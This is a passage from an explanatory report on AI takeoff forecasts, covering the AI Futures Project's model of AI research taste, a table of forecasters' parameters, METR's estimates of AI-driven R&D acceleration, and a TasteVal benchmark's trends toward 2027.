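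In August the AI Futures Project, the group behind the model, made two changes that matter for taste. It began to simulate training runs explicitly, because a better algorithm doesn't make AI researchers smarter until the company has trained a new model with it. This made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower. Lifland also raised his estimates of how fast AI's taste improves and how far the best researchers exceed the median, after seeing early results from P-Zero Research's test of research taste.

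These small changes bring Lifland's result close to the line between slowing down and speeding up. The table recalculates m from each forecaster's published medians, keeping β at 0.315 and assuming nothing else in the December calculation changed. "Slope" is the model's measure of how quickly AI's taste rises as effective compute grows.

| Forecaster | Slope | Best researcher's taste, compared with the median | m | Each doubling of research speed, from taste alone |
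|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 20% longer than the last |
| Lifland, after | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Brendan Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

Without a ceiling, the thousandfold improvement in software from the earlier example takes about 2 years with Kokotajlo's values and 3.2 years with Lifland's original values. With a ceiling at the best human, it still takes 9 years, because m no longer matters once taste stops improving. The faster a forecaster expects taste to improve, the more their forecast depends on taste having room to improve.

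By November the forecasters were much more alarmed. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of this was below 4 per cent. All the forecasters now expect an AI equal to the best human researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

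They reached that date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration gave a median of February. In the typical one of these simulations, AI had only a median researcher's taste in September 2026, so most of the acceleration had happened without superhuman judgement.

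Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns had appeared at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI.) This is evidence against the view that computing power or data is already holding progress back, but much weaker evidence against a ceiling on research taste. A ceiling at three times the best human's level would have little effect on a company whose AI systems hadn't yet matched the best human.

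TasteVal could reveal a ceiling sooner, because the best system is already ahead of the experts on its tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the leading models' taste multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At this rate, it would rise from 2.3 times the best expert to 10 times in another six or seven months, and to 1,000 times in a little over two years. But the quality of the models' final results kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The models may be reaching good answers much faster without finding much better ones.

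The test would also reach its limit before taste did. An AI with a multiplier of 1,000 would have to match 40 hours of an expert's experiments in under two and a half minutes of chip time, which is too short for most training runs. Long before the multiplier got that high, the time it takes to run a single experiment would determine the score.
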